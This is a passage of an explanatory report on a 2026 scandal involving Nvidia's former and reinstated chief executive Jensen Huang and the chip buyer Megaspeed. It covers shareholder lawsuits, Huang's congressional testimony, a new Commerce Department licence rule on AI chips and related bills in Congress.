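Reliance is easier to prove because courts usually presume it. Under the "fraud on the market" doctrine, the price of a widely traded share reflects all public information, so anyone who buys at that price indirectly relies on what the company has said. KTMC (2026), a law firm that represents investors, reports that in March 2026 a judge in the same court applied this presumption against Nvidia in an older case.

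The same doctrine creates a problem for Kistenmacher. If prices quickly reflect public information, they should have reflected the alleged affair after the report of 29 October, yet the shares barely moved over the next few days. Nvidia can argue that the falls of 9 and 10 November must therefore have had another cause. The plaintiffs can reply that anonymous claims are easy to dismiss and that Huang's admission was new information. Nvidia's shares diverged from other chip shares on 9 November, which favours the plaintiffs.

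The cause of the fall on 12 November is more open to dispute. Nvidia can argue that investors sold because they were losing a valuable chief executive, not because they had learned that an old statement was false. The plaintiffs will probably answer that his departure was the risk Nvidia had concealed.

### What an investor could recover

The complaint cites three falls in the share price, on 9, 10 and 12 November, totalling $25.29. Few investors could recover that much, because federal law limits damages to the difference between what an investor paid and the average closing price over the 90 days after the truth came out. A lasting rebound would therefore reduce what Nvidia might owe.

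If that average is $170, someone who bought at $186.64 on 6 November and kept the shares could recover at most $16.64 a share, and someone who bought at $160 on 8 July 2025 could recover nothing. An investor who bought at the October record would have a much higher limit but would still have to exclude losses from falls unrelated to the alleged fraud, including the one after the midterms.

An older case gives some idea of what the new one might cost. Investors sued Nvidia and Huang in 2018 under the same two sections of the law, over statements about sales to cryptocurrency miners. On 24 November 2026, the day after Huang's reinstatement, their lawyers asked a court to approve a $290 million settlement, according to BLB&G's *In re NVIDIA Corporation Securities Litigation*. That is less than six hours of Nvidia's revenue at the October rate. Nvidia is far larger now, so the new case could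 cost much more, but a settlement 30 times that size would be less than two weeks' profit.

### The suits on Nvidia's behalf

Another shareholder, Steve Schnipper, filed a derivative suit on 18 November. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues a company's leaders on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. The defendants are Huang, Kress and Nvidia's current and former directors. Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Derivative Suit Names Jensen Huang, Others* (2026) lists claims including breach of duty, gross mismanagement and misleading proxy statements, the documents that shareholders receive before they vote. Schnipper also wants changes in how Nvidia is run, and wants the defendants to contribute to whatever the company has to pay in the class action.

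Before such a case can go ahead, the shareholder normally has to ask the board to sue or show that asking would be pointless. Schnipper can argue that the directors are unlikely to sue themselves. He can also cite their unanimous vote to bring Huang back, five days after the lawsuit was filed, which suggests they would not sue their chief executive either.

Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair* describes a more serious accusation, that directors and executives earned $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring warning signs about the affair. Insiders often sell heavily when a company's shares have risen as much as Nvidia's, and many executives schedule their sales months ahead, which can protect them legally. The plaintiff would need to show that particular people knew of the affair or the Megaspeed inquiry when they decided to sell, and Huang is the only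 one who certainly knew of the affair.

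## What Jensen Huang told Congress

Huang testified to Congress under oath twice in the first three days of December 2026. The answer most likely to cause trouble is his plain statement that he learned only "quite a bit later" that Nvidia had blocked Megaspeed. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, swore that he told Huang at once. Critics have concentrated instead on how often Huang said he could not remember.

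### The two sessions

Two House committees, the Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP, questioned Huang behind closed doors on 1 December. The Select Committee deals with competition between the United States and China's ruling party. The committees' Republican chairmen, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, led the session. The senior Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Ro Khanna, also asked questions, according to IANS's *Republican House chairmen release Nvidia chief Huang's interview transcript* (2026). Accounts of the session's length range from nearly 11 hours to nearly 12, probably because some include the breaks. The chairmen released a 253-page transcript on 4 December.

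The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public on 3 December for just over three hours. It had invited him in a letter of 4 June, months before the affair became public, to discuss export controls and Nvidia's business in China (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

The House committees questioned Teter, also under oath, on the day between Huang's two appearances. They published Teter's transcript on 7 December, so Huang finished testifying before he could read it.

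### Sales to Megaspeed and when they stopped

Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries or how much revenue it had brought in, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's Republicans issued that list on the night of the interview. Its claim about revenue is a little unfair. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang transcript shows ‘a willful blindness’, House chairs say* that Huang put the sales at "a few billion dollars", which fits the customs records.

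Huang said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, but he could not confirm when, and he did not recall knowing why Megaspeed went on the no-sell list. "Nobody asked me," he said. He said Megaspeed was a small customer by then. He also said the affair could not have affected whether colleagues told him, because none of them knew about it.

Teter remembers being much more direct with Huang. "I told him that we should do it, and he accepted it," he testified, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026).

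Teter also disputed when Nvidia put Megaspeed on the list. The Justice and Commerce departments and an Nvidia spokesman have said it was June 2025. Teter testified that he ordered the block in October 2025, after Megaspeed stopped Nvidia's staff from inspecting its Malaysian site properly. He recalled Megaspeed saying that they could not open crates because the Malaysian government was carrying out its own inspection. He said Nvidia had not given the US government the June date and suggested that officials might have read it in the press.

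Both dates could be partly right, since Nvidia may have stopped taking orders in June and made the ban formal in October. Teter said he was "only sure" about October. This sequence might also explain part of Huang's answer, because October is well after June. But it would not explain how Huang accepted a decision that, by his own account, nobody asked him about.

If Teter is right about October, Nvidia was still willing to supply Megaspeed more than three months after BIS agents inspected the company. That would lengthen the period in which Nvidia's sales are hardest to defend. It would also make Nvidia's public comments about the ban in October 2025 less misleading, because the ban would have been either very new or not yet in force.

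Nvidia told The New York Times that month that its staff had just visited Megaspeed and found no evidence of diversion. If Teter was describing the same visit, the staff found none partly because they could not look inside the crates.

An October ban would also fit better with the unnamed source's claim that Teter had blamed bad publicity, since the press reported on the inquiry that month. But under oath, Teter gave the obstructed inspection as his reason.

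### How Nvidia checked the buyer

Huang told the House that he did not know what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed or Alice Huang, though he used to think the company had "good operations". He said Nvidia's site visits had found nothing to support the smuggling claims, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). He repeatedly said that Teter, the general counsel, was responsible and had "ultimate control" of export compliance. Teter called it a "team and companywide effort" but acknowledged that the compliance department reported to his legal team.

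Teter's answers make the site visits less reassuring. He said that Nvidia's team had not physically verified every chip and that he could not rule out small-scale or later diversion. He also did not know whether even 50 missing Blackwell chips would have raised concern, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026). Fifty GB300s would not fill one rack and would cost about $2.2 million at the price Megaspeed paid. Teter also said that Megaspeed's ownership structure and lack of revenue had raised no red flags when Nvidia took it on as a customer.

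Teter testified that Nvidia does not automatically tell server makers when it puts a company on the no-sell list. Aivres may therefore not have known about the ban, which is the best explanation so far for why $787 million of hardware reached Megaspeed in November 2025.

But Teter also confirmed that Nvidia can see who its server makers' customers are. He accepted that Nvidia must not ship chips to a server maker if Nvidia knows they will go to a cloud company that is diverting them. Being able to see the buyers will make it harder for Nvidia to argue that it didn't know where its chips were going. How much harder depends largely on whether it sees the names before the servers ship or only afterwards.

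In the Senate, Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, asked Jensen Huang about the holding company through which Alice Huang owned Megaspeed in 2023. He said he had never heard of it, according to *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). He said that, as far as he recalled, Megaspeed was a Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner. He also said that Nvidia's ban had nothing to do with ownership. Two days earlier, he had told the House that he did not know the reason for the ban.

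### Alice Huang and Megaspeed's orders

Jensen Huang told Gallego that he met Alice Huang at the end of 2023, at a dinner Nvidia hosted in South-East Asia for new cloud customers. If so, Nvidia had probably approved Megaspeed as a partner before the two Huangs met, which would mean the approval was not a favour to her.

Huang told the House that he did not know her husband, Kang Wei, but press reports say Kang introduced the two and had known Huang for about a decade. Huang's denial should be fairly easy to check, and a photograph or old messages showing that he knew Kang could damage his credibility more than forgetting any sales figure would.

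Jensen Huang said he and Alice Huang had a business and an intimate relationship, which he regretted. Their communication was "sporadic" from late 2023 until a few months before the interview. He could not recall whether the relationship had led to more business conversations, according to Raw Story's *'Do you have a memory disorder?'* (2026). His answer leaves the question of favouritism open.

Huang was firmer in denying that she had ever lobbied him to oppose tighter export controls, press Trump for chip sales to China or reveal what he and Trump discussed. In his opening statement to the House, he said he had never given her confidential or sensitive information, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*. He also said he had not believed she was a spy and had never received a defensive briefing about her. He told Gallego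 that he first learned of the suspicion from The New York Times' recent reporting.

Huang's denial about information is broad, but it depends on what he considered sensitive. A remark about which customers were waiting for chips might have seemed like small talk to him but been very useful to a Chinese buyer.

Teter testified that Jensen Huang met Alice Huang again in China in May 2026, and that she asked him for a job at Nvidia. Gooding's *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* places the meeting during Trump's trip there. By then Nvidia had blocked her former company for more than half a year, and Singapore had given her a stern warning and barred her from returning. The meeting falls within the period when US officials say she was in contact with a Chinese intelligence officer. Asking for a job is not evidence of spying, but Jensen Huang met her long after he had good reason to keep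 his distance.

### The devices in Shanghai

House staff asked Huang whether Alice Huang had ever had unmonitored access to his phone or laptop. He first said he did not believe so. They then asked whether he had ever fallen asleep in or left a room where she could reach his devices. He said he had, in Shanghai, and believed it was in 2024. He said the devices were a PC and a smartphone. They held non-public information about Nvidia's business, but he did not believe they held any about its dealings with the government.

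On the night of the interview, the House Foreign Affairs Committee wrote that Alice Huang "had unmonitored access" to the devices. Three days later, it wrote in *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) that she "could have had access". The second version is closer to what Jensen Huang said, because he admitted that she had an opportunity but not that she touched anything. A locked and encrypted laptop would also have been hard to read in one night without special tools.

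The Shanghai stay came before the contact with Chinese intelligence that US officials describe, which began in the spring of 2025. That helps him somewhat, but she may have had earlier contact.

Teter testified that Nvidia trains employees to use loaner devices when they travel to certain countries. A loaner normally holds only what the traveller needs for the trip, so much less was at risk if Huang took one. If he took his everyday laptop instead, and China is one of those countries, he ignored his own company's security advice.

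### His security clearance

Huang believed he held an active US security clearance during the affair. Asked which one, he said, "I'm not certain, sir." Stanciuc reports that Huang did not know which agency had granted it, did not recall any briefing on its obligations and was unfamiliar with the term TS/SCI, meaning top-secret information with extra restrictions on access. He also did not recall telling the government about his contact with Alice Huang.

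People with access to classified information generally have to report a continuing intimate relationship with a foreign national, even if they do not suspect the person of spying. Jensen Huang said he never thought Alice Huang was a spy, but that does not settle whether he should have reported her.

In the Senate, Huang said he did not recall filling out the clearance forms himself and that his lawyer had told him they were "filled out properly." His lawyer told him this only after The New York Times' report, so the advice can't explain why he reported nothing in the years before. Gallego said Huang had acknowledged never telling Nvidia's board about the affair.

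The most likely penalty for failing to report a relationship is losing the clearance. Knowingly giving a false answer on a form would be a crime. The consequences for Nvidia depend on how much classified work it does, because a company that does such work normally needs a senior executive with a clearance.

### Contacts with officials about the inquiry

Huang recalled discussing Megaspeed with Teter but did not recall the details. Teter said that Raymond Teh, a senior Nvidia executive, told him in the spring or summer of 2025 about a meeting on Singapore's investigation of Alice Huang. A lawyer for Megaspeed had attended, along with Huang and another Nvidia executive, Jay Puri. Teter understood that senior executives wanted him to "find out what's going on".

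After the Singapore police questioned Alice Huang, Teter spoke to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to learn more about the Megaspeed investigation. He then told Megaspeed's lawyer about his conversations with BIS.

This is more serious than the email that alarmed Commerce's agents, because a company under investigation learned through Nvidia some of what BIS had said about its case. If Teter passed on only that BIS had concerns and wanted records, he did little harm. Details of the evidence or the agents' plans would have been much more useful to Megaspeed. Nvidia also had its own reasons to find out whether a large customer was in trouble.

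The chairmen say Nvidia approached the US government because Alice Huang had asked for information about the Singapore investigation. If they are right, this is the clearest known example of Nvidia doing something for her that it might not have done for another customer.

Huang also described contacts with the White House. He had spoken to Trump after the House asked him to testify, but said they did not discuss his testimony. Trump called him twice while Huang was out of his job, according to Mollman and Feldman. Vice President JD Vance offered by phone to have officials reassure Nvidia's board. Huang passed the offer on to the directors, so he helped arrange the assurances about his return that the board later cited.

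### The criticism and the replies

Moolenaar and Mast said Huang had shown "willful blindness" to his role in national security and that his inability to recall basic facts was a serious concern. Mast had used the phrase on the night of the interview, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*. The committee counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), he also claimed no knowledge of China's Ministry of State Security or of the law that requires Chinese citizens to help it, and said he would sell chips to a company involved in genocide if the sale were legal.

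The chairmen used "willful blindness" to criticize Huang for not taking Chinese espionage seriously, not in its legal sense of deliberate ignorance. That criticism of his judgement would not prove a violation of export law.

*Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress* (Wang, 2026) reports that senators from both parties accused Huang of misleading investors and lying to the public. Republicans Katie Britt and Pete Ricketts were particularly harsh. Britt attributed his mistakes to arrogance rather than naivety, and Ricketts questioned his credibility and wanted to subpoena Nvidia's directors.

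Huang's critics have their best evidence in his changing statements about smuggling. In 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and dismissed such reports as "fake news and Huawei propaganda". On 1 December he told the House that he had seen reports of smuggling and was "not denying it". Two days later he told the Senate that he believed it was happening. The shareholders suing Nvidia could use this change, but they would still have to show that he knew his earlier statements were wrong when he made them.

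Huang told the senators, "I made statements that were truthful," according to *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* (Bell, 2026). He said he believed Nvidia had complied with all export control and national security laws, and that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. He blamed smuggling on a long supply chain with "too many points of leakages". According to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, his prepared statement said that Nvidia had not knowingly sold advanced chips to any company that diverted them. The word "knowingly" makes this hard to disprove, and his belief about Megaspeed is weak evidence because he could not recall what checks Nvidia had made on it.

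Teter gave Nvidia's fullest reply, which did not help Huang much. Teter disagreed with Huang's testimony on several occasions, according to *Nvidia's chief lawyer 'didn't know what Jensen Huang was thinking', transcript reveals* (Combs, 2026). He also declined to accept responsibility for the damage to Nvidia's credibility.

No member of either chamber seems to have defended Huang's answers outright. The House chairmen praised his "brilliance" while criticising almost everything else. Gallego said he did not think Huang had sold chips to Megaspeed out of love or sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party, but accused him of selling out the country to keep the share price high. The hearing may have been friendlier than it appears in the published extracts, because Decoding Fox News omitted senators who let Huang talk at length from its edit of the first hour.

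### What a failure to recall can show

The two counts add up to 260, or about one for every page of the transcript. If a page holds six to eight questions, investigators asked between about 1,500 and 2,000, and Huang gave one of those two answers to roughly 13% to 17% of them. That share is high, but investigators often ask the same question several ways, and each non-answer adds to the count. "I don't know" can also be a proper answer, since lawyers routinely tell witnesses not to guess, especially under oath.

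The subjects Huang forgot are more informative than how many there were. A chief executive with 60 direct reports might well not know how many chips went to one customer that made up perhaps 2% of sales. It is harder to believe that he could not remember whether an affair with that customer's boss had led to more business conversations. He did remember other details, such as that Trump had asked for 50% of the revenue from H200 sales to China and that Huang had proposed 15%.

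The Foreign Affairs Committee complained that Huang had had 27 days to prepare. For part of that time he was not Nvidia's chief executive and may not have had normal access to its records. He still had more than two weeks to ask for a sales figure, and it is reasonable to infer that he or his lawyers preferred him to testify only from memory.

A failure to recall can't show whether Huang knew Megaspeed was diverting chips or whether he gave its orders special treatment. Telling an honest lapse from a false one requires evidence beyond the transcript. Falsely claiming not to remember can be perjury, but prosecutors would have to prove that he did remember when he answered. They would probably need something like a recent message in which he discussed the same subject in detail.

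Huang's definite answers are riskier for him. He and Teter both testified under oath, and at least one of them is wrong. A dated email showing that Teter told him about the block in October 2025 would directly contradict Huang's statement "I didn't know until later", though he could still say he was mistaken, which is not a crime.

### What Nvidia's records could settle

Many of the open questions do not depend on anyone's memory. Nvidia should have records that could answer most of them.

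| Question | What Huang said | Records that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| When did Nvidia block Megaspeed, and when did Huang find out? | He learned "quite a bit later" | The edit history of the no-sell list, and Teter's messages to Huang |
| Did Huang help Megaspeed get chips? | He could not recall whether the affair led to more business talks | Requests for chip allocations, and emails between his office and the sales staff |
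| Who asked Teter to approach BIS? | He recalled talking to Teter about Megaspeed, but not the details | Notes of the meeting with Megaspeed's lawyer, and Teter's emails |
| What could Alice Huang have seen in Shanghai? | Company data, but he believed nothing on government dealings | Loaner-device records, backups and login records |
| Did Huang report the relationship? | He did not recall doing so | Clearance forms and security files |

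Huang said he routinely deletes his messages and could not recall whether he had deleted any he exchanged with Trump, so some of the evidence may be gone. A company has to preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit or an investigation. In the Megaspeed matter, that duty began no later than May 2025, when Commerce sent its broad request for sales records, and probably earlier.

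If Huang deleted business messages about Megaspeed after that, a judge could penalise Nvidia in the shareholder case. The heaviest penalties, such as telling jurors to assume the messages were damaging, require proof that he meant to keep the messages from the shareholders. Deleting a message from one phone doesn't remove it from the recipient's phone, and Nvidia may have its own copies.

Shortly before the House released Huang's transcript, Nvidia told the securities regulator that its internal investigation into his actions had found "material weaknesses" in its internal control over financial reporting and that it was delaying its quarterly report, according to NPR. A material weakness means there is a reasonable possibility that the company's controls would miss a significant error in its accounts. It does not mean that anyone has found such an error, or show which of Huang's answers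 were true.

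## The response of the White House, the cabinet and Congress

President Trump defended both Huang and the Commerce Department in November 2026, while his Treasury secretary and members of both parties pushed for stricter control of Nvidia's chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote a licence rule that could affect far more of Nvidia's sales than the blacklisting of Megaspeed does. Congress is close to passing three more measures, one of which would ban sales of Nvidia's best chips to China for at least 18 months.

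### The president and the cabinet

Trump presented Huang's return as good for the American economy as well as for Nvidia. After the board's reversal, he called Huang a "Great Patriot and National Treasure" and relayed the attorney general's assurance that the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Orton reports that just before the announcement, Trump had gone further and told a PBS reporter that Huang "did absolutely nothing wrong from that standpoint". The attorney general's assurance doesn't support that claim, because prosecutors were still investigating Megaspeed, which Nvidia supplied, and a lack of evidence against Huang partway through an investigation doesn't clear him.

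Trump did not extend the assurance to Nvidia itself. In the same post he wrote that the company should continue its internal investigation of its compliance with export controls.

Cabinet members argued publicly about who had let Megaspeed stay off the blacklist for so long. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce in a CNBC interview the day after Huang resigned. Trump backed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the following week, though according to ChinaTechNews he also said he understood both sides.

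Bessent's department nevertheless gained a larger role in export policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the new licence rule and described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Commerce may have wanted to distance itself from a rule the industry would dislike, or the other departments may have insisted on the credit.

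The scandal probably affected the timing of the rule more than its content. Commerce issued the 132-page rule four days after Huang resigned, which is too little time to have drafted it. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the industry had generally expected some of the changes.

The change in who writes the policy could affect Nvidia for longer than the rule does. Tim Teter's contacts with the head of BIS are less useful to the company if other departments write the policy, though Huang still has direct access to Trump.

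### Pressure from Congress

Senate Democrats were already pressing Trump on AI chips before anyone reported the affair. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes a news conference on 23 September at which Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim spoke about Trump's meeting with China's president. The scandal gave them a specific case to cite. Huamani and Madhani report that after the reinstatement, Schumer said the administration's haste "underscores the need for Congress to act" and promised that Democrats would investigate any wrongdoing by the administration, Huang or other Nvidia executives. Democrats did well in the November midterms, and their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas in any chamber they control from January.

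Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, criticized Lutnick in a letter to him. She accused his department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite warnings from other agencies, and said it had suspended its administrative inquiry after the Justice Department asked for the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Her complaint about the delay is the stronger of the two, because Commerce could have blacklisted Megaspeed without finishing the inquiry.

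Republicans were also impatient. Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have set a 30-day deadline for a decision on Megaspeed and imposed interim restrictions, giving legal force to Nvidia's own ban almost at once. The Commerce Department listed Megaspeed within about a week of the proposal, making the bill largely unnecessary, and it is not one of the three chip measures in the defence bill. But it could serve as a model if Congress wants a quick decision about another of Nvidia's customers.

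At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Republican Jim Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had lobbied in 2025 against his earlier chip bill, the Gain AI Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Banks said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. The Pakistani news site that published the article also reports that senators have voted to subpoena Lutnick if he skips a hearing on 17 December about Nvidia chips in China.

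The same day, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the new chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The site also carried a report that Senator Tom Cotton, another Republican, would pursue an Nvidia investigation even if it implicated Trump.

### What the licence rule covers

The rule has two separate requirements, which press accounts often merge. ChinaTechNews describes it as a duty on data-centre operators in five countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes new limits on data centres in countries under US arms embargoes. The rule's text is broader than either account.

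Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips to or within Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil now needs a licence, whether the seller is Nvidia, a server maker or a local reseller. Chips for companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent, such as Microsoft, are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

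The other requirement applies worldwide and depends on who uses the chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, and about 760 H100s reach the threshold. They would fill 95 ordinary servers and draw around one megawatt.

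That threshold is low for a commercial data centre. The $1.1 billion agreement between Megaspeed and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex was for 44,820 petaflops, or about 717 million TPP, which is 60 times the threshold. Nvidia recently demanded that its partners sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms, which is a far looser requirement. A partner with 10,000 H100s could meet it while selling 49% of its capacity to Chinese customers, but that 49% would be more than six times the government's threshold.

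An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across several sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network. The rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator that buys chips for a Japanese customer needs a licence to rent them to a Chinese one above the threshold. Operators that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

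The Bureau of Industry and Security decides applications under the worldwide requirement case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, because it sees less danger in them. This could spare some rentals by Chinese internet companies, but a group like Alibaba both runs online shops and develops AI models, so an operator would have to know which work its chips were doing.

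The new rule requires chip exporters such as Nvidia to look into their customers' direct and indirect ownership. Nvidia's compliance team looked up Megaspeed's shareholders and was satisfied, but it would now also need to ask who was going to rent the machines.

The rule may also affect how the government treats past sales. Renting chips to Chinese companies was generally legal in 2024 and 2025, but Morrison Foerster says the rule includes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments that such companies used remotely. BIS could use those assertions to argue that some of the deployments had needed licences all along, and Nvidia's partners would probably fight that in court.

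Commerce put the rule into effect without the usual notice-and-comment period, relying on the Export Control Reform Act. BIS is now taking comments and could still change the threshold or the list of countries.

### How much of Nvidia's revenue needs a licence

Nvidia's regional figures seem to show a very large exposure. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, the company attributed $23.7 billion of revenue, or 18%, to Singapore. The same share of its $115.8 billion revenue for the quarter to October 2026 would be about $21 billion.

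But that figure shows where Nvidia sent the bills. Large customers buy through Singapore and have the servers delivered elsewhere, and Nvidia said that less than 2% of that year's revenue came from goods shipped to Singapore. In August 2025 it added that US-based customers accounted for more than 99% of the data-centre computing revenue it billed there. The five-country requirement exempts US-based customers, so nearly all of the $21 billion is probably exempt.

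Reporting revenue by billing location also hides sales that the rule covers. Aivres is based in California, so Nvidia would probably have recorded the chips that Aivres sent on to Megaspeed as American revenue, and a table of revenue by region would not show the transfer.

Megaspeed's purchases, about 1.7% of Nvidia's annual data-centre sales by The New York Times' count, are a better starting point for an estimate. If Megaspeed, Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, accounted for between a third and all of what non-American companies bought there, those companies would have bought between 1.7% and about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre sales.

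EconoTimes reports that data centres brought in $89 billion of Nvidia's $96.2 billion in revenue in the quarter before October's. If the proportion was similar in the October quarter, the sales that now need a licence are worth about $2 billion to $5.5 billion a quarter. This estimate is rough because Megaspeed's share of the market is a guess, the shipment values include other companies' parts, and Brazil is left out.

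Nvidia would lose only part of that amount, because BIS will approve some applications. If BIS refuses an application, Nvidia can sell those chips to another customer as long as demand for its best chips exceeds supply. Delays may do more damage than refusals, since a customer that doesn't know when its servers will arrive can't easily sign a lease or borrow money.

The worldwide requirement could affect more revenue than the five-country one, but a regional breakdown of Nvidia's revenue can't show how much, because a data centre in Japan or Europe might depend on Chinese customers. Apex's deposits with Megaspeed show how large the sums can be even for a single customer.

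### The three bills in the defence package

Congress attached the bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy, because it has passed one every year for more than half a century. The version under negotiation in early December would do the following:

| Bill | Who has to act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Nvidia and other AI chipmakers | No sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months |
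| AI Overwatch Act | Commerce Department | A 30-day period in which Congress can block licences for other advanced chips, plus limits on remote access |
| Chip Security Act | Commerce Department, then exporters | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Makers of chip-making equipment, including ASML and Tokyo Electron | Limits on selling equipment to China, and US permission to service restricted tools there |

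Lawmakers had moved to include all three bills in the defence legislation by July 2026, months before the scandal. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Nvidia and its rival AMD were then lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions (Mills 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). Scott's approval on 3 December was the last that negotiators needed to include the bills in the final package. Faisal cites a Bloomberg report that the negotiators expected to release the text within days. Both chambers still have to pass that text, and Trump has to sign it.

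In 2025 Nvidia successfully lobbied, with White House support, to have the Gain AI Act removed from that year's defence bill. Repeating that would be much harder now, because Huang has since acknowledged the smuggling and Republicans who might have helped the company are criticising him in public.

The ban in the AI Overwatch Act would cost Nvidia little at first, since Washington doesn't allow Blackwell sales to China anyway. The main change is that Trump could no longer permit them by himself. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China and has told investors to expect no Chinese revenue, although it still sold $2.4 billion of weaker chips there last quarter. That is about 2% of its sales. Nvidia would lose the chance to build a much larger Chinese business if relations improved, and 18 months is a long time for a company that releases new chips roughly every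 year.

The 30-day period could slow any return of the H200 to the Chinese market. If the final text follows the procedure for foreign arms sales, Congress could block a licence only by passing a resolution, which the president could veto. Congress would block few licences this way, but Chinese buyers could not count on delivery until the period had ended.

The Chip Security Act most directly addresses the problem in the Megaspeed case, where neither Nvidia nor the government could say where tens of thousands of chips were. One way to track a running chip is to time its replies to a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and Shanghai is some 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip between them takes at least 38 milliseconds. A chip that replies to a Singapore server in five milliseconds therefore cannot be in Shanghai.

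This method does not work on chips that nobody has switched on, and Nvidia said Megaspeed's missing chips were in warehouses. Inspectors would still have to count those, which is presumably why the bill also allows inventory monitoring.

Nvidia has started to move in this direction by itself. On 30 November, the day before Huang's House interview, it said it would require customers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. The company has strongly opposed building remote "kill switches" or hidden access into its chips, arguing in 2025 that hackers could exploit them. Tracking software that the customer knowingly installs avoids most of that objection, but a customer that intends to smuggle chips might remove the software.

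The MATCH Act would affect Nvidia only indirectly, by making it harder for Chinese firms to produce competing chips. That should help Nvidia in third countries. US allies would have 150 days to align their export controls. Negotiators have already softened the bill, which would originally have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted tools in China.

### The arguments over tighter controls

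Supporters of the licence rule argue that the older controls made little sense without it. A Chinese company could not legally buy a cluster of Blackwell chips for use in Johor, but it could rent the same cluster and train the same model. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that such computing power could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The supporters' argument is hard to rebut if restricting chips is worthwhile, because a model is as useful to its owner whether it is trained in Malaysia or Shanghai.

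According to Warren, the three bills call for the United States to withhold both chips and chipmaking machines from China and to tag every exported chip. Leading AI developers, including OpenAI, also support the bills. They may believe the security case, but the bills would also help them commercially, because they compete with Chinese developers and need the same scarce chips.

Nvidia's argument for spreading American technology also applies to rentals. Renting chips to Chinese firms abroad keeps those firms dependent on Nvidia's hardware and software and leaves the machines in countries where US officials can at least ask to see them. Refusing the rentals gives Chinese developers another reason to use Huawei's chips.

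This argument depends on whether Chinese manufacturers could supply enough chips to replace Nvidia's. If they could, the rule would mostly transfer sales to Huawei. If Huawei could not even meet demand inside China, a Malaysian operator that failed to get a licence would probably have to go without the chips, and the restriction would work as intended. The MATCH Act is meant to keep Chinese production low, so it strengthens the case for the other controls.

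A more practical objection is that BIS may not cope with the extra work. It investigated Megaspeed for about two years before listing it, and it must now judge licence applications for five countries and for data centres worldwide. Dishonest buyers could lie on those applications, as they do on shipping papers. Still, a licence requirement lets officials ask questions before the chips leave, instead of learning about them from customs data a year later. Tracking would do more to catch diversion, but only the licence rule covers rentals.

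### Singapore, Malaysia and China

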